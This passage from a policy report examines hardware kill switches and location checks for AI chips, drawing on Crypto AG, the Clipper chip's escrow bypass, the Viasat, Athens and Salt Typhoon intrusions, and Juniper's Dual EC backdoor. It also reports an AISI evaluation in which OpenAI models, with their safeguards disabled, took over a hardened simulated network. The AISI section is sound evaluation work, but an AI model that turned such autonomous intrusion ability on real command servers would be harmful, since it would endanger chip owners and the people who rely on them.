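These cases justify suspicion of any state that has power over a supplier, and a buyer who applies it only to American chips or only to Chinese inverters is taking sides. The United States and West Germany secretly weakened products sold to customers, including allies, and Israel booby-trapped commercial products. China's government has strong legal and political power over its companies, and the weak evidence for the Super Micro story is no reason to trust that government more.

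A claim that a particular chip contains a backdoor needs evidence about that chip. The history of Crypto AG would be the same whether or not Nvidia's H20 had a kill switch, so it cannot show whether the H20 has one. Evidence about the H20 would have to come from the chip or the people who made it: an undocumented command in the firmware, traffic that its operators cannot explain, an internal document, or an engineer's testimony. Juerg Spoerndli, who tested Crypto's machines with Caflisch, had this kind of evidence when he concluded that 100 characters of encrypted text and the matching original were enough to break the code.

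Suppliers' denials also deserve caution, because a company hiding access in its equipment would say much the same as an innocent one. In 1994 Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television and disputed allegations that he knew to be true. According to the CIA history, he may have saved the programme by doing so.

Crypto AG's machines and the NSA's beacons were for eavesdropping, which stays useful for as long as it is secret. But the first widespread use of a kill switch would reveal it, so a state that had one would probably save it for a crisis, as Israel kept its pagers working until it wanted them to explode. The lack of any known remote shutdown of a data-centre GPU is therefore only weak reassurance.

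The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. This kept their own messages safe from its machines, although American spies still learned a good deal from other countries' dealings with Moscow and Beijing. It can likewise be sensible to refuse to buy a chip on suspicion alone, but accusing its maker of building in a backdoor requires evidence from the chip.

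## The Clipper chip and key escrow in the 1990s

In April 1993 the US government openly proposed building access into commercial equipment, whereas Crypto AG's customers had not known that two spy agencies could read their messages. The government's Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, and federal agencies would keep the keys needed to decrypt them. This was a form of key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of users' encryption keys so that the state can obtain them. The chip was defunct by about 1996, and Nvidia now cites it as a reason not to put kill switches in AI chips.

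### What the government wanted

Encryption that protects a company's secrets from thieves can also keep the police from listening to a drug gang's calls. The Clinton administration hoped to spread strong encryption without losing wiretaps, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). Its programme was voluntary and gave the police no new powers to listen, so they would still need legal authority for each wiretap, normally a court order.

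The key escrow plan was a response to a device that AT&T announced in 1992, which customers could plug in between a phone and its handset to encrypt their calls. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials worried that criminals would use the device, so the NSA hurriedly designed a system that police could decrypt, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new ones, which cost over $1,000 each. The Justice Department was to pay for its purchases out of forfeited assets, under a directive in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993).

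The government also had leverage through export law. Americans could encrypt their calls as they liked, but encryption counted as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, manufacturers often sold one weak version everywhere to avoid making two. The administration suggested that Clipper products might be easier to export, though at first it promised only to consider licences case by case.

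When asked whether it would restrict other encryption if the plan failed, the administration called this "a fundamental policy question" and left it open. The suspicion that a ban might follow had some basis, since a classified 1992 FBI report quoted by Jarvis and Martin had argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time.

### How a Clipper call worked

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept classified. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, a secret number made up of 80 ones and zeros, while the usual commercial cipher, DES, used a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, times as many keys for an attacker to try.

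According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the government let outside experts examine Skipjack, and they estimated that in 36 years, breaking it by trying every key would cost as much as breaking DES did at the time of their review. This is consistent with the rule of thumb that the cost of computing halves every 18 months. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and each extra bit takes one halving to offset.

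The system used three kinds of key:

| Key | What it encrypted | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The conversation | The two phones, for one call |
| Unit key, different in every chip | The copy of the session key meant for the police | The chip, with half at each of two agencies |
| Family key, the same in every chip | The whole field that carried that copy | Every chip, and the government |

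A call went as follows:

1. The two phones agreed on a new session key by exchanging messages from which an eavesdropper could not work it out.
2. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It added its own 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the other data so that a receiver can detect changes.
3. The chip encrypted all of this with the family key. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, which was 32 + 80 + 16 = 128 bits long.
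4. The phones exchanged access fields, and a chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid one.

Police with a warrant would record both the call and the access field. They would decrypt the field with the family key to find the chip's serial number, then send the number and proof of their authority to the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department. Each of these two agencies would return its half of the unit key. The police would combine the halves to get the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

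Each "half" was as long as the full key. To combine the halves, the police would compare them bit by bit and write 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If NIST held 1011 and the Treasury held 0110, the key would be 1101. An official who saw only NIST's 1011 would learn nothing about the key, because every four-bit key would still be possible. The split therefore protected well against one corrupt official or a theft from one agency.

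The escrow system gave less protection once the police had a chip's complete unit key, because that key did not change from call to call. Anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every recorded call that carried the chip's access field, including calls from before the warrant. Anyone with the family key could also read the chip's serial number without asking either escrow agency, and so could tell which device was calling.

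### How Blaze defeated the escrow

The NSA gave Blaze prototypes of a PC card for encrypting e-mail and files, which contained a related chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reports that the chip relied entirely on the checksum to make sure that users sent a genuine access field.

The receiving chip knew the session key but not the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted copy for the police was genuine. It could check only whether the 16-bit checksum was right for this session. A 16-bit number has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender could keep generating random strings and testing them on their own card until one passed. Each test took about 38 milliseconds:

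average search time = 65,536 × 0.038 s ≈ 2,490 s ≈ 42 minutes

The receiver's card would accept the false field and decrypt the message normally. An investigator would also see a valid checksum, but the serial number and the encrypted key would be random bits. The user would therefore have the full strength of Skipjack without the escrow.

Blaze built a file-encryption program that did this. A wait of 42 minutes might not matter much for e-mail and stored files, but it was too long for setting up a telephone call, and a caller could not usually do the search in advance because each call used a new session key. Sixty cards working together could cut the wait to under 45 seconds. Blaze did not test the attack on a Clipper phone.

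Two people who both wanted to avoid the escrow had a quicker method. The receiver could generate a valid access field on their own card and feed it back to that card, so the sender never had to transmit one. In some modes this garbled the first block of the message, so the sender would put a dummy block at the front.

A longer checksum would have made the search impractical. With 32 bits, one card would have needed about five years on average, but a checksum that long would not have fit in the 128-bit field without a redesign. Blaze also considered having the chip limit how many false fields it would accept, perhaps destroying itself after too many. But an attacker could then have disabled an honest user's device by injecting noise into the line.

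The government answered in June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which quotes an earlier draft of the paper that put the search at 28 minutes. NIST said that its researchers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature and had accepted this, and that anyone wanting to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption. NIST's defence of the engineering was reasonable, but in making it NIST conceded one of the critics' main points, that criminals could easily avoid Clipper.

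### The danger from the stored keys

The flaw Blaze found harmed only the government's aim of keeping access for the police. It did not let anyone listen to someone else's calls, and Blaze stressed that it did not weaken the system for the people communicating. He noted that in one sense it made them safer, because it removed the access field as a way in.

The stored keys would have put users at risk even if the checksum had been perfect. A thief who obtained both agencies' databases and the family key could have decrypted the recorded calls of any Clipper phone, and so could dishonest officials at the two agencies working together. Blaze later listed the growing database of users' keys as the first of the fundamental problems that made key escrow unworkable.

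Nvidia's 2025 statement nearly conflates these two problems when it refers to flaws that let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The people who could exploit the flaw Blaze found were users protecting their own messages from the government. The stored keys are a much better example of Nvidia's concern that a mandated control could let attackers in.

### Why Clipper and its successors failed

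The public response was hostile. NIST invited comments on the plan in 1993, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. People who write to a standards agency are not a representative sample, but a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip. An online petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures. AT&T itself belonged to a group of companies and privacy advocates that wrote to President Clinton with their concerns.

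Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who led the outside review of Skipjack, defended Clipper, arguing that escrow balanced individual privacy against the good of society. NIST pointed out that most people's calls had minimal protection at the time. For someone with an ordinary phone, a Clipper device would have improved privacy against everyone except the government. After a policy review, the administration decided to go ahead (White House, *Statement of the Press Secretary*, 1994). It adopted the technology as a federal standard that February.

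Few people bought the Clipper chip. AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on it, and the Justice Department seems to have been the only large customer. The chip made devices more expensive just as software was making encryption almost free. Users could already download Pretty Good Privacy, Philip Zimmermann's 1991 program for encrypting e-mail and files.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final blow to Clipper. Blaze himself writes that he may have hastened its end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder design. His account better fits the phones' weak sales, since customers had little reason to buy them even before he published.

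Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin warned in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that a chip built for wiretapping could cost American companies sales if comparable products without that feature were available abroad. Drawing on documents and about a dozen interviews with people involved in the policy, Jarvis and Martin conclude that fear of limiting the American technology industry's global growth was decisive in ending escrow. These losses were only predicted, because too few companies made escrowed products for anyone to measure how many foreign buyers would have refused them.

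The government had meanwhile turned to software. Under the new plans, usually called "key recovery", certified private companies could hold the keys in place of federal agencies. From 1996 the government let exporters sell stronger encryption abroad if they agreed to keep the keys recoverable.

In 1996 a study by the US National Academies concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages", as Abelson, Anderson and colleagues note in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The paper also lists resistance from the European Union among the reasons the US government gave up on escrow. In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, without requiring escrow.

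Encryption did not make wiretaps useless, as officials had feared it would, at least in the next decade. According to Abelson and colleagues, an FBI unit had warned in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. But Blaze found that in the latest annual figures available in 2011, American investigators had met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. He thought they had adapted by getting data from the computers at either end, where it is usually unencrypted. These figures predate the strong default encryption that Apple and Google announced for phones in 2014, which led police and intelligence officials to argue for access again.

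### The case against stored keys

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists made the fullest technical case against the government's plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that the main problems came from the government's requirements, so a better design could not remove them. The government wanted nearly all encryption products to give it quick access without the user's knowledge. US rules at the time gave the companies holding keys two hours to answer a request.

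The government's key escrow plans lacked safeguards that a company has when it recovers its own lost keys. The company can do so openly, and the manager usually knows the person asking. Under the plans, a key's owner would not know about a request and so could not object to a fraudulent one. The companies holding keys would have to recognise genuine requests from more than 17,000 American police forces and other agencies, as well as foreign ones. A criminal who stole an officer's electronic signature could use it to forge requests for other people's keys.

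Storing keys would also end forward secrecy, in which devices delete the key after each call so that a later theft cannot expose the call. If someone stores the keys in case the police ask for them, old calls remain at risk for as long as the keys exist.

The group did not think splitting the keys would solve these problems. Splitting them would at least double the cost of running the service, and the police would still need a fast way to reassemble the keys, a process attackers could target. The group estimated that a worldwide system could cost many billions of dollars.

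Abelson and colleagues showed that key recovery would be risky and expensive, but chose not to assess how much it would help the police. They argued that its supporters had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks and costs. Critics of mandated controls sometimes make the broader claim that experts have shown every form of government access to be unjustifiable.

All eleven returned to the subject in 2015, with four new co-authors, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted data. Comey said he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and argued that companies should design access in from the start rather than improvise it later. *Keys Under Doormats* replies that even with an openly designed entrance, anyone who stole the keys would have the same access as the police. It adds that the access would interact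 with other features in products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and that engineers would struggle to test these interactions because the police would use the access in secret. By then the paper could also cite intruders who had abused existing wiretap systems.

The 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats" argued that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. If the United States and Britain could demand access, China could too, and companies would have to decide which governments to obey. The paper asked whether a British developer whose messaging app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access.

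### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Clipper is a better comparison for some controls on AI chips than for others. Checking a chip's location requires only the chip's public key, so, unlike with Clipper, no agency has to store copies of the owners' secrets. A theft could still expose records of chips' locations or the chip maker's signing key, though that key exists even without a location requirement.

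A licensing scheme is more like escrow because its issuer must protect a secret key for as long as any chip depends on it, yet use it for every renewal. Abelson and colleagues identified the same difficulty in key recovery, where the secret had to be both closely guarded and constantly available. A stolen licensing key would let smugglers keep their chips running but would not decrypt anyone's data, whereas Clipper's keys would have let a thief listen to private calls.

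A location check would reveal much less about each chip owner than a Clipper wiretap revealed about a suspect, because Clipper gave investigators the content of calls, while a location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. It is most similar to the serial number in Clipper's access field, which identified the device without revealing the conversation. But police needed a legal reason to intercept each suspect's calls, whereas the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of all the exported chips it covers and who is using them, whether or not anyone suspected the owners.

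Blaze's attack would not work on a location check. Clipper's receiving chip had to accept a field that it could not fully verify, while a landmark server can check an AI chip's signature directly. Guessing a modern signature would take something like 2<sup>128</sup> attempts instead of 2<sup>16</sup>. Blaze's warning about repairs is more relevant, because noise on the line could have disabled a Clipper device that counted false fields. Similarly, if an AI chip shut down after several failed location checks, anyone who could disrupt its connection might be able to stop it.

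The biggest difference between Clipper and the Chip Security Act is the buyer's freedom to refuse. Clipper was voluntary, so customers could simply not buy it. Under the Act, the US government could make location checks a condition of exporting a chip. The key-recovery plans of the later 1990s are a closer match to the Act than Clipper is, because they also used export permission to get a control into products.

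Those plans faced stronger foreign competition than AI chip makers have so far. Good encryption was available outside the United States, often for free, and any competent programmer could copy it. Advanced AI chips take years to design and need some of the world's most complex factories, and customers' software may not run well on a rival's chip. A foreign cloud company that dislikes location checks might therefore buy the American chip anyway and look for another supplier over the following years. The US government could then require the checks without an immediate fall in sales, and learn only later how many customers had left because of them.

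## How criminals and foreign states could take over a mandated control

A buyer who fully trusted the US government might still object to a mandated control, because someone else could learn to use it. Criminals could threaten to shut down a cloud company's chips unless it paid, and a hostile state could shut them down at the start of a war. Either could steal the key used to authenticate commands, break into the server that sends them, recruit an employee, exploit a flaw in the control's code, or trigger the control with a false signal. US law does not yet require controls in AI chips, so the evidence for these risks comes from phone networks, firewalls, satellite modems and servers.

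### Stolen keys

Hackers have already stolen signing keys from Nvidia, although nobody has shown that they took the keys for its chips' firmware. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the company and leaked two code-signing certificates, along with the private keys that let anyone sign Windows software in Nvidia's name. The group had given Nvidia until 4 March to make its drivers open source, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

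Windows still accepted drivers signed with two leaked Nvidia certificates, although one had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. A few hours after one security specialist pointed this out, another found malware signed with the certificates. Microsoft can revoke a certificate so that Windows rejects it, but it does so only after someone reports the abuse, as Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* explains.

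A key's expiry date therefore helps only if the device enforces it. Enforcement is harder on a chip than on a Windows computer, because a data centre may not update its chips' firmware for months, and an air-gapped data centre may never receive a list of revoked keys. A stolen key could keep working on those chips long after the maker had replaced it.

What a thief could do depends on which key they stole. With the firmware key, they could add any function the circuits allow, but they would still have to get the firmware installed. With a key for stop commands, they could disable connected chips directly. A licensing key would be much less useful for sabotage because it can only keep chips running. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would do better to disable the issuer's servers and wait for the licences to run out.

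### Genuine commands from an intruder

An intruder who controls the command server does not need to steal a key. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives the sequence:

1. The attackers got in through a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from elsewhere.
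2. They moved through the trusted management network to the part from which operators ran the modems.
3. They sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once.
4. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to join the network.

The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could repair a modem, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often the quickest way to restore service. American officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research centre.

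Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' firmware or used the firmware update process, so checking firmware signatures would not have stopped the attack. Signing each command might have helped, but only if the intruders could not use the key. Companies often keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder on the server connected to the module cannot copy the key, but can use the module to sign commands.

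A daily limit on stop commands would reduce the damage an intruder could do. If the module signed at most 100 a day, they would need 100 days to disable 10,000 chips, and somebody would probably notice well before then. The limit would also apply to the issuing state, which might want to disable all 10,000 in an emergency.

### Wiretap systems that outsiders used

Many governments require phone companies to be able to tap calls for the police, which makes wiretap systems the closest precedent for a mandated control. In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, unknown intruders installed software in three of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. They used it to tap about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, several other ministers, military officers and peace activists. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation,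 partly from testimony to a Greek parliamentary inquiry.

The exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, had a function that copied a call to a second line for the police. Normally, an operator would enter each court-approved request in a separate management program, and an auditor could compare the requests with the taps that were running. Vodafone had not bought that program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the copying function anyway. The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the exchange so that they could start taps directly, and sent the copied calls to their own mobile phones. They also altered the commands that technicians used to list the running programs.

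On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised code. Vodafone removed the code within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. A later server upgrade wiped access logs, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books on its normal schedule. As of 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

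Prevelakis and Spinellis say that help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but that there was no conclusive evidence of it. For 15 years, an Athens company had written much of the exchange software under contract to Ericsson, so many local engineers had the necessary skills. The case is therefore only weak evidence about corrupt insiders. Crypto AG is better evidence that one employee can change a product, since Mengia Caflisch's unusually strong algorithm went into 50 machines before executives noticed. An engineer at a chip maker with worse motives could try to change a control in the same way.

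The Athens case is a warning against building a disabling function into every chip and promising to leave it switched off. Vodafone was not using the wiretap function and did not have the program that supervised it, so its staff had little reason to check for taps. If Vodafone had had the full system, an audit might have exposed the taps, though the intruders could have tried to fool the auditors too.

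A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to build wiretap systems into their networks. In 2024 investigators found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had reached some of these systems. The campaign affected about 80 telecom providers in the United States and abroad, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). A senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not always the way in. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap systems.

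The wiretap law therefore explains only part of the breach, but the systems it required gave the hackers more to steal once they were inside. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom the Americans were watching. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of chips' locations and users, which would be a similar target.

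A government that requires access may also neglect to secure it. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that US officials received a warning in about 2022 that weaknesses in the country's telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation. The Federal Communications Commission adopted safeguards in response to the Salt Typhoon hacks but later rolled them back. In September 2026, two senators proposed voluntary best practices with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

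### A constant that someone replaced

Attackers can also alter a product before its maker releases it, and the maker then signs the altered version as genuine. This happened to the US company Juniper, whose firewalls used a random-number generator called Dual EC.

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers for its keys. The NSA pushed NIST to include the random number generator Dual EC in a standard, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). Researchers had doubts about Dual EC by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its products.

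Dual EC keeps a secret number, called its state, and has two public constants. It uses one constant to turn the state into an output and the other to turn it into the next state. A toy version, with ordinary remainders in place of the elliptic curves that Dual EC uses, shows the problem. Let the constants be Q = 5 and P = 10, and keep only remainders after dividing by 23. If the state is 7:

- the output is 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125, which leaves 17
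- the next state is 10<sup>7</sup> = 10,000,000, which leaves 14

An eavesdropper who sees the output, 17, should not be able to find the next state. But suppose that whoever picked the constants chose P by cubing Q, since 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 leaves 10. That person can cube the output: 17<sup>3</sup> = 4,913, which leaves 14. They now have the next state and can predict every later output. In general, if P = Q<sup>d</sup> and the state is s:

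output<sup>d</sup> = (Q<sup>s</sup>)<sup>d</sup> = (Q<sup>d</sup>)<sup>s</sup> = P<sup>s</sup> = next state

With numbers this small, anyone could find that d is 3. In the real generator, finding d from the constants is impractical, so only someone who had chosen the constants with this in mind would know d. Newspapers later described leaked documents that referred to a backdoor in Dual EC, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. NIST acknowledged that the standard did not explain where its default constants came from, according to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016).

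Juniper had generated its own constant for Dual EC instead of using the standard one. In December 2015 it announced that an attacker had replaced that constant in its source code. Unauthorised parties had exploited Dual EC in Juniper's devices from 2012 to 2015 to decrypt private network traffic, according to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017).

The intruders only had to put in a constant whose secret they knew, even if they didn't know the NSA's secret, if it had one. Such a change is hard to spot in a code review because one long random-looking number looks much like another. A control in an AI chip would contain a similar number, the public key the chip uses to check that commands come from the control's issuer. Anyone who replaced that key with their own in the maker's source code could command every chip that ran the resulting firmware.

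### Flaws and false signals

In June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's management-controller software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA, 2025). The flaw let an attacker bypass the controller's login. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to *A Historic First*, a post by Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw.

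Such controllers run beneath the server's operating system, where ordinary security software cannot detect them. Eclypsium, which sells protection against these attacks, warns that an attacker in control of one could restart the server endlessly or send it enough voltage to damage it permanently. Its remarks about AI data centres describe possible attacks. CISA confirmed in its notice that attackers used the flaw, but did not identify the victims.

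Only a server's owner is supposed to hold the management controller's powers, but a mistake in how it checked who was sending commands gave them to strangers. The controller wasn't designed as a kill switch, but code for a mandated control would need a similar check and could contain a similar mistake. In rented servers, the control would also have to resist tampering by customers. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that someone could plant firmware in a rented server's management controller and that the firmware would remain when the next customer took over.

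An attacker might not need to break into the control if they could use its safety rule against the owner. Delay checks are vulnerable to this. In IAPS's example of the chip in Tokyo, if an attacker flooded the company's connection and slowed every reply by 4.2 milliseconds, the check could no longer rule out that the chip was in Shanghai.

The server could defend against this by repeating the check and keeping only the fastest reply, so the attacker would have to delay every reply. An attacker could keep this up for a while. In the Viasat attack, hostile traffic from some modems made it hard, for several hours, for others to stay online. If the chip shut itself down after a failed check, the attacker would have a kill switch without obtaining the key.

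### Splitting the key

One remedy for stolen keys and corrupt insiders is to require several keys for each command. Suppose that any given key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. This figure is only for illustration, since nobody has reliable statistics on such thefts. The chance of losing a single key at some point in ten years is:

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose that a command needs two of three keys, that thefts are independent, and that the issuer replaces all three every year. A thief must get at least two in the same year. There are three ways to steal exactly two and one way to steal all three:

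3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.000298

Over ten years this comes to 1 − (1 − 0.000298)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.3%. Much of the improvement comes from replacing the keys every year. If the issuer never changed them, the risk would be about 2.6%, because a thief could take one key in the second year and another in the eighth. Replacement helps only if chips reject the old keys, and Windows did not reject Nvidia's expired certificates.

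| Arrangement | Chance over ten years that a thief can issue commands |
|---|---|
| One key | 9.6% |
| Two of three keys, never replaced | 2.6% |
| Two of three keys, replaced yearly | 0.3% |
| Two of three keys, replaced yearly, with a 0.5% yearly chance that one event exposes them all | 5.2% |

The last row shows how much the protection depends on the keyholders being independent. If all three use the same security module, one flaw in its software can expose every key. If the same contractor maintains their computers, a thief has to corrupt only one person. Even a shared risk of one in 200 a year raises the ten-year figure from 0.3% to 5.2%, and adding more keyholders with the same software or contractor would barely reduce it.

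Attackers can also trick the people who hold the keys by altering the software those people share. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve each transfer. The thieves had altered the software that showed the signers what they were approving, so they did not need to steal the signers' keys.

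A government order could also undermine the key holders' independence. If three American companies held the keys, the US government could order all three to sign, and better security at each company would not make this less likely. Bill Foster's plan to spread keys among six countries would protect against an order from one government, but not against an agreement among four of them.

Splitting the keys protects a licensing scheme less against sabotage than against theft. An attacker who wants to stop license renewals can take keyholders offline instead of stealing their keys. Under a two-of-three rule, disabling two is enough. Requiring all three to sign would make theft harder, but disabling any one would then stop renewals.

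### How much risk a new control adds

Defenders of mandated controls can reply that chips already accept signed firmware, so anyone who stole the maker's firmware key could add a kill switch even without a mandate. On this view, a fair comparison counts only the risk that the new control adds, which is very little for a location check with no disable command.

The reply is sound if the control uses the existing key and update process, because the ten-year risk of a stolen key then stays at 9.6% in the example. If the control has a separate key with the same yearly risk, the ten-year risk of at least one stolen key rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. The issuer could reduce the added risk by splitting the new key.

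But this sum leaves out a protection that operators have against bad updates. They can usually test an update on a few machines and decline to install it on the rest. A control that can disable chips has to remove that protection, because a stop command would be pointless if the operator could decline it. The difference mattered in the Viasat attack, where the attackers disabled modems with management commands and, as far as Viasat could tell, did not tamper with the update process.

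Licences would also have to be signed far more often than firmware. A maker signs new firmware occasionally and can keep the key in a vault between releases. One million chips on 90-day licences would need about 11,000 licences a day, so in practice the licence key would have to be connected to an automated server. If a government agency held the key or approved the requests, its staff and computers would become targets along with the maker's.

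The wiretap cases partly support the defenders. The Athens intruders could rewrite the exchange's software, so they might eventually have built their own tap, but the ready-made function saved them that work. Some of Salt Typhoon's hackers were also already in the network when they reached the wiretap systems. In both cases the built-in access made the intrusion more damaging but was not its only cause, and a disabling function in a chip would probably have the same effect.

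The defenders' argument largely holds for location checks. An attacker who sent a false request would get only a signed reply from the chip. The checking code could have flaws, but a chipmaker could run it as ordinary software with few privileges, separate from the firmware that controls power and speed. The stored results of the checks are a more serious risk. The defenders' argument is also weaker if failed checks automatically disable chips.

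### Attacks run by AI

The 1% used above would be too low if breaking into well-defended networks became easy. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model had first completed the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

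The Zero Energy network had separate corporate, management and research sections and a dedicated workstation for its most powerful administrators. The issuer of chip commands would probably want similar defences around its server. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses and build some of their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

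The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had no hardware security module guarding a signing key, and dangerous commands did not need anyone's approval. The results therefore do not show how likely an attacker would be to take over a real command server.

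They do suggest that attackers could afford many attempts. At $168 per attempt, a success would cost about $16,800 on average if a better-defended server fell to only one attempt in 100. Criminals cannot easily use these two models with the safeguards removed, and each failed attempt might alert the defenders. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, helped by cheap and capable open models. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions still work against them.

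Split keys lose some of their advantage as attackers improve. If the yearly chance of a key being stolen tripled from 1% to 3%, the ten-year risk for a single key would rise from 9.6% to about 26%. If a thief needed two of three keys, and all three were replaced every year, the risk would rise from 0.3% to 2.6%. That is nearly nine times as much, because the thief has to succeed twice. The real increase could be larger, since a model that found a way into one keyholder's network could try the same method on the others within hours.

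Keeping the keys off the network would protect them from these attacks. A licence issuer could sign six months of licences in one session on an isolated computer, and staff could carry the files out. Signing a stop command could likewise require two officials to open a vault and read the command first. Stopping a chip would then take hours instead of seconds, and an owner already holding six months of licences could keep computing until they expired.

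## China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chip already contained controls, though no US law required them in AI chips at the time. The CAC has reportedly also told Chinese companies not to buy some of Nvidia's chips. It has not published any evidence of a backdoor.

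### The return of the H20

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again on 14 July. Nvidia made $17 billion in sales in China in its financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its total, according to Reuters. By the end of July, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by DW.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained the decision on CNBC on 15 July. According to the newsletter ARPU, he said the United States was not selling China even its "third-best" chips, but wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

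Some of China's senior leaders found this insulting, the Financial Times later reported. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* names three agencies that then worked together against the H20: the CAC, the industry ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. Within a week of the interview, the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds, according to a summary of the same report by the technology site Notebookcheck. The CAC did this through "window guidance", private advice that Chinese companies rarely ignore. If the report is right, the CAC was acting against the chip before it publicly asked Nvidia for an explanation.

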